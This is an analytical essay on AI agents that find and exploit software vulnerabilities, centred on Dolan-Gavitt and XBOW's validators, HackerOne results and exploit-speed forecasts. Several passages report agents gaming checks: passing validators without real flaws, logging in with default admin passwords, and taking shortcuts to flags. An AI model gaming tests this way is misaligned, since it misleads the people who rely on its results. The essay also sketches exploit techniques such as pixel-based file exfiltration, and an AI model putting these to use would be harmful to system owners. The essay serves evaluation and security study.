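A validator that checks the wrong thing can count a failed attack as a success. Fan and colleagues report that an early version of CVE-Bench, a test built from real vulnerabilities, looked for the wait command in the database's log. The command could appear there without having run, and a later audit estimated that this flaw could overstate agents' performance by 32.5%.

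Stricter checks can reject real flaws. If an agent reports that it can read any file on a server, the validator could require one request that returns the server's password file. This test is easy to satisfy, so it lets through more false positives. The validator could instead require a program that takes any filename and returns that file's contents. That is much harder to fake, but the test would reject a real flaw that exposes only certain files. Agents sometimes satisfied a validator without finding a real flaw, although Dolan-Gavitt considers canaries fairly resistant to this because a random string is hard to guess.

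Capturing a flag doesn't always prove skill, either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined runs by six models and found that, for the median model, 62% of the flags recovered on Cybench came from genuine exploits and the rest from shortcuts. Similarly, recovering a canary from a real application proves a vulnerability only if there is no other way to get the string.

### The search through Docker Hub

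Validators made large-scale searches for vulnerabilities practical. Docker Hub is a public library of software packaged to run with little setup. Dolan-Gavitt and his colleagues listed about 25 million of its repositories and ranked them by features such as download count and date of last update. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess whether each candidate looked like a mature web application where the planned attacks made sense.

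The researchers planted canaries in the applications that passed and had agents attack each one 100 times per kind of flaw, for up to four kinds. The agents could read the application's code, which helped them find more flaws. The researchers also had to change default passwords, because many "solves" otherwise came from agents just logging in as the administrator.

By the time of the talk, the team had reported 174 vulnerabilities and received 22 CVE numbers. The slides list another 154 as pending, for a total of 176, two more than the number reported. About 650 more findings had yet to be reported. Finding the maintainers and sending them the reports was the hardest part to automate.

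The agent found one flaw in Apache Druid, a database system. Druid can pass a visitor's request to another of its components, and it built the destination address by joining pieces of text. A visitor could alter the address so that Druid fetched a page from a different server. The canary was on an internal web server that the agent was not supposed to reach, so its appearance in the reply confirmed the flaw. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-27888.

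Many of the other vulnerabilities were less serious. Reflected cross-site scripting, which usually works only if the attacker gets a victim to open a specially made link, made up 46% of those reported. Flaws that let an attacker run commands on the server made up 6.3%, or about 11, and there was one SQL injection. The search also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the agents missed, a gap that LAVA's planted bugs were meant to fill.

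### How close to zero?

The talk's slides don't support "zero false positives" as a general claim. Some validators for live websites rely on rules of thumb, and Dolan-Gavitt labelled these as having "somewhat higher" rates of false positives. Even a canary can produce a false positive when the software is working as its owner intends. Many programs for home storage devices, for example, are designed to let a user read every file on the device, so an agent that reads the canary there hasn't found a vulnerability.

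Some kinds of flaw are also hard to check automatically. A validator would need the rules of the business to determine whether one customer should be able to see another's invoice. A system can report fewer false positives by leaving such cases out, but then it misses the real flaws among them. Zero false positives is best read as a goal for the kinds of flaw that leave clear evidence.

In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW writes that its validation "sometimes" uses a language model. Dolan-Gavitt said in August 2025 that models could not yet be trusted to check their own work on vulnerabilities. He thought this might change, noting that models had recently won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly by checking their own work.

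### First place on HackerOne

XBOW's agents faced a harder test on real companies' software through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. In these programmes, companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities and often pay for them. The agents worked without seeing the source code, and XBOW announced on 24 June 2025 that they had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard.

The leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation, not earnings. Reputation reflects how many reports a hacker submits and what share the companies accept. *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that XBOW's profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, well below what a professional bug hunter makes.

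XBOW says it submitted nearly 1,060 reports, although the categories it lists add up to 1,044.

| Status | Meaning | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company dealt with the problem | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | The company accepted the report but had not resolved it | 303 | 29% |
| New or pending | No decision yet | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the problem | 208 | 20% |
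| Informative | The company saw no need to act | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | Mostly reports that XBOW withdrew | 36 | 3% |

The same article claims that programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. The companies had accepted 433 of the 886 reports they had decided on, or 49%. Counting duplicates raises the share to 72%, a fairer measure of accuracy because a duplicate is normally a real flaw that someone else found first. Some of the other 28% may also have been technically correct, since XBOW says that many of the "informative" reports concerned kinds of flaw that a company's policy excluded.

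For the 90 days before the announcement, XBOW counted 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports, and says the companies set these ratings. The total is 885, but the companies had accepted or marked as duplicates only 641 reports over the whole period, so at least 244 of the rated reports were undecided or had not led to any action. NYU Tandon gave a total of 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's figures.

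XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submitting it, which the company says was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Staff also helped work out which targets each programme allowed, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Ziegler's statement that there was "no human in the loop" can therefore apply only to finding and exploiting the flaws. XBOW does not say how many reports its reviewers held back, so the acceptance rate reflects the work of the agents and the reviewers together.

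The ranking has outside support because HackerOne calculates it and the companies decide which reports to accept. Public records also back up some of the finds, including CVE-2025-49493, a flaw in Akamai's CloudTest. But most bug bounty reports are private, and the breakdown by status and severity comes only from XBOW.

Critics questioned both the quality of the finds and the fairness of the contest. One of them, in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, called the finds "surface material". Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, disagreed and promised to publish more complex examples. Ziegler later described an attack in which an agent started from a minor flaw and took 48 steps to reach a file on the server, which it recovered from the pixels of an image. The attack shows that the agents could go beyond simple flaws, though it may not have been typical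 of their reports.

Others objected to ranking a company with a staff and a large computing budget against individuals. HackerOne partly agreed and separated companies from individuals in its bounty rankings. In *Hacking in the Age of AI*, HackerOne argued that automated hackers can cover more ground but that serious findings "still come from human insight". HackerOne has an interest in this view because its business depends on human researchers.

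XBOW took first place in the global ranking for the second quarter of 2025, then stopped competing for position. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) wrote that the company would keep using the site to try experimental features but would mainly test customers' software before release.

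## His public views on attackers, defenders and risk

Dolan-Gavitt also makes his case informally, through software for others to try and accounts of individual attacks. For example, FauxPilot, which he describes as "locally hosted AI code completions", let people run an assistant like Copilot on their own machines. It showed that a coding assistant can work without a large company's servers, but unlike the Copilot study, it did not test whether the assistant's suggestions were secure.

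He gave his fullest recent account of his views in an interview on the Smashing Security podcast episode *High-speed train hacks and homicidal lawnmowers*, released on 21 May 2026. XBOW sponsored the episode and sells the kind of testing he recommends. The transcript is automatic and has "Expo" in place of "XBOW", so it is more reliable for his arguments than for his exact words.

In the interview, he described in more detail what appears to be the attack in which XBOW's agent recovered a file from the pixels of an image. The target was TiTiler, an open-source program that serves maps and satellite images. Because the server returned only images, the agent encoded each character of the password file as the difference in brightness between one pixel and the next, then decoded the result. A single success doesn't show how often similar attempts fail, and podcast guests rarely discuss failed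 attempts.

### What he thinks models and people are good at

Dolan-Gavitt thinks models' two main strengths are persistence and broad knowledge. An agent can keep trying for days, while he would have stopped for lunch. A penetration tester facing the control system of a water treatment plant would have to read up on water treatment. A model's training may already have covered how a certain pump should run at 70% of capacity, and the model could use that to predict that turning it up to 90% would probably do damage.

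Dolan-Gavitt thinks people are still better than AI agents at planning a campaign. A person might ask an agent to look for three kinds of flaw separately, then give it the results and ask whether any of the flaws combine into a stronger attack. XBOW plans the campaign and leaves the individual steps to the agents. He said attackers were working in a similar way, with people using coding assistants to help run attacks on targets including a water plant.

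### Six months to fix the world's software

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give the model to large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, with $100 million in free credits.

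Dolan-Gavitt thought this gave defenders a head start of about six months, and said that fixing all the world's software in that time was "never going to happen". Well-staffed teams might fix some of the flaws in their products. But he predicted that after six months, anyone would be able to download a model with very similar abilities. He expected more attacks at that point, but hoped a new balance would follow once developers used the same models to secure their code before deploying it.

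He was right that repairs would be slow. Davi Ottenheimer, a harsh critic of Anthropic, notes that people had checked about 1,750 of the model's findings and confirmed 1,587 as real, but that Anthropic reported only 75 fixes. That is under 5% of the confirmed findings, although some other repairs were probably under way.

Models are also less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and the researchers picked difficult vulnerabilities, but overworked maintainers need the most help with difficult flaws.

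His forecast about downloadable models looks roughly right. The research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. By that estimate, downloadable models would match the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, in October or early November, slightly before his deadline.

However, a general estimate doesn't show that any particular open model has matched Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For recognising flaws, though, six months may have been too long. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could already recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used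 to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

It is harder to check whether the pain will be short. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), security leaders Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told CyberScoop they expected about two very difficult years. Dolan-Gavitt gave no date for the new balance, so his hope and their warning could both be correct.

In another interview, summarised in XBOW's *Why Claude Mythos Changes Cybersecurity Forever*, he argued that limiting access to such models may help defenders for a while but that similar tools will spread anyway. This is the closest he comes to a view on policy. He has said little in public about regulation or about AI systems escaping human control, and his forecasts about hacking don't imply a position on either.

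### Why he thinks fast exploitation is new

Some people compare AI models to fuzzers, which also found a large number of bugs without causing a disaster. Dolan-Gavitt replies that finding a bug was only part of an attacker's work. Turning it into an exploit could take an expert weeks, so many bugs were not worth the effort.

His main example was a memory flaw XBOW had found in software that might run on millions of servers. An agent took 51 hours to produce a working exploit of about 200 steps. A colleague with many years of experience said the same job would have taken him a couple of weeks. Two working weeks come to about 80 hours, so the agent was not dramatically faster per hour. Much of its advantage came from working without stopping, and an attacker can also run many agents at once.

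He infers from this that disclosure and patching have to speed up. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maker time to release a fix before they publish the details. Users then need time to install the fix, while attackers can study it to find the flaw. A company that takes 30 days to install an update is exposed for 10 days if attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, and for 28 days if they need only 2.

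Dolan-Gavitt said that the details of the 51-hour case were still to come. *Dead.Letter* (Kirschbaum and Luksenberg, 2026), posted on XBOW's blog on 12 May, describes the closest published match, a flaw in the widely used mail server Exim. It too was a memory flaw, and XBOW used the time before disclosure to see how far people and AI could each get in exploiting it. The podcast came out nine days after the post, but Dolan-Gavitt may have recorded the interview before the post appeared.

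If the two cases are the same, his account left out an important limit. According to a daily.dev summary of the news coverage, XBOW's AI system succeeded only on simplified versions of the target. A human researcher with help from a model won on a version protected by address randomisation, a standard defence that makes memory locations hard for an attacker to predict. The researcher concluded that models were not yet ready to write exploits for production software on their own.

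XBOW had a stronger result by August. In six days, its researchers and agents built an exploit that let a web page in Google's Chrome browser run programs on the user's Windows computer. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) reports in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that Google paid $250,000 for it, the first reward of that size under rules introduced in April. XBOW estimates that the exploit affected a billion users. Google has since fixed all three bugs involved, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

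Before language models, such an exploit would have taken a team of four about six to nine months, according to XBOW's post. The agents used roughly $40,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. That figure excludes pay for the researchers, who did a good deal of the work. They chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. The six days also followed XBOW's first Chrome submission, which had taken two months, so the team did not start from nothing. The result is good evidence that experts with agents can work very quickly, but weaker evidence about what a novice could do.

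Others have had similar results. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had GPT-5.2 attack a small JavaScript engine protected by several modern defences. One run produced a working exploit in just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents he was running in parallel. Anthropic says that an unreleased model built five working exploit chains against major platforms in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). Epoch AI's findings support Dolan-Gavitt's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. It found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them, partly because Glasswing had also increased spending on the search.

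Disclosure is also under strain. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, reported in November that deadlines were shrinking and that details of two serious flaws, PHP2Shell and Java4Shell, had leaked before their agreed publication dates. The PHP developers had to rush out their release. The leaks show how little spare time the disclosure process allows, but they don't establish that faster exploit writing was the cause, since leaks also happened before AI.

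Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects much of the alarm about speed. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that worms have spread by themselves since 1988 and argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks don't require AI. He is mainly discussing how fast an attack spreads, whereas Dolan-Gavitt is discussing how fast someone can prepare one, so both can be right. If Hutchins's defences work, a company that has them has less need to install every patch within a day or two, but software makers still have less time to produce the patches.

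### Can defenders get there first?

Dolan-Gavitt believes defenders have a "definitive advantage" in one respect. Developers decide when to release their software, and attackers usually can't examine it before then. Developers can therefore attack it themselves with the best available models and fix the flaws they find before releasing it.

Testing before release works best for new software from a company with plenty of staff. Google's Chrome team fits that description. *Stronger with every update*, which Google published on 30 July 2026, describes how the team used AI to find, sort and patch flaws and how it was speeding up its updates. Yet XBOW began building its winning exploit three days later. Testing makes an attacker's job harder, but even Google could not find every flaw first.

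The advantage is much smaller for software already in use. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, gives the example of a Windows XP machine still running at an airport because nobody has updated the software that depends on it. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), Ellis argues that AI is widening the attackers' lead, since they can adopt a new model immediately while organisations need budgets and approvals to change an old system. Many open-source projects have no budget, and a volunteer who receives a hundred valid reports still has to write, test and release the fixes.

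Attackers can also sometimes see a fix before users receive it. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* describes groups that exploited two Chrome flaws after fixes had appeared in the browser's public source code but before they reached the released version. The security company Proofpoint thought the attackers had probably worked backwards from the fixes.

In describing what XBOW offers, Dolan-Gavitt said that some of the most serious vulnerabilities appear only when a customer combines several pieces of software and configures them for real use. The developer of one piece can't test every such combination before release. Dolan-Gavitt is right that testing early helps, but it gives a lasting advantage only to those who can also keep testing and updating their software after release.

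### Will better models replace XBOW?

The podcast's host asked whether improving models would eventually put XBOW out of business. Dolan-Gavitt answered that the company would still add value through orchestration (dividing up the work and giving models the right tools) and through validation, which he had credited for XBOW's success on HackerOne.

Nine days earlier, XBOW had published *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), which describes how the company tested models on old versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. An agent could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if it produced an exploit that XBOW could validate. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. These figures are relative, so if Opus had missed 20 vulnerabilities in 100, a 42% reduction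 would mean that Mythos Preview missed about 12.

XBOW also tried removing either the source code or access to the running website. Losing the website hurt performance more, even though every vulnerability in the test was visible in the code. This supports Dolan-Gavitt's view that a model needs more than source code. But an agent had to produce a working exploit to pass, which is difficult without a site to try it on, so the test favoured live access. The test also doesn't show that XBOW must provide that access, since a rival or a customer's own staff could.

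Mythos Preview was less impressive at judging whether particular scripts were safe to run against a target. In XBOW's test, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. It often followed the letter of a rule but missed the intention. XBOW had chosen borderline cases, so the model would probably do better on ordinary commands, but one bad command can damage a customer's website. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1% with prompts that XBOW had tuned for it, which suggests that careful preparation can matter more than a stronger model.

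XBOW also has a role in choosing which model to use for each job, because models differ in cost. Anthropic planned to charge about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model, and XBOW found that it could get more accuracy for less money by giving another model more time, although prices change too quickly for this comparison to last.

Separate validation may become less necessary. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview produced fewer false positives than earlier models, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by building an exploit. But on curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and reported four that were not real.
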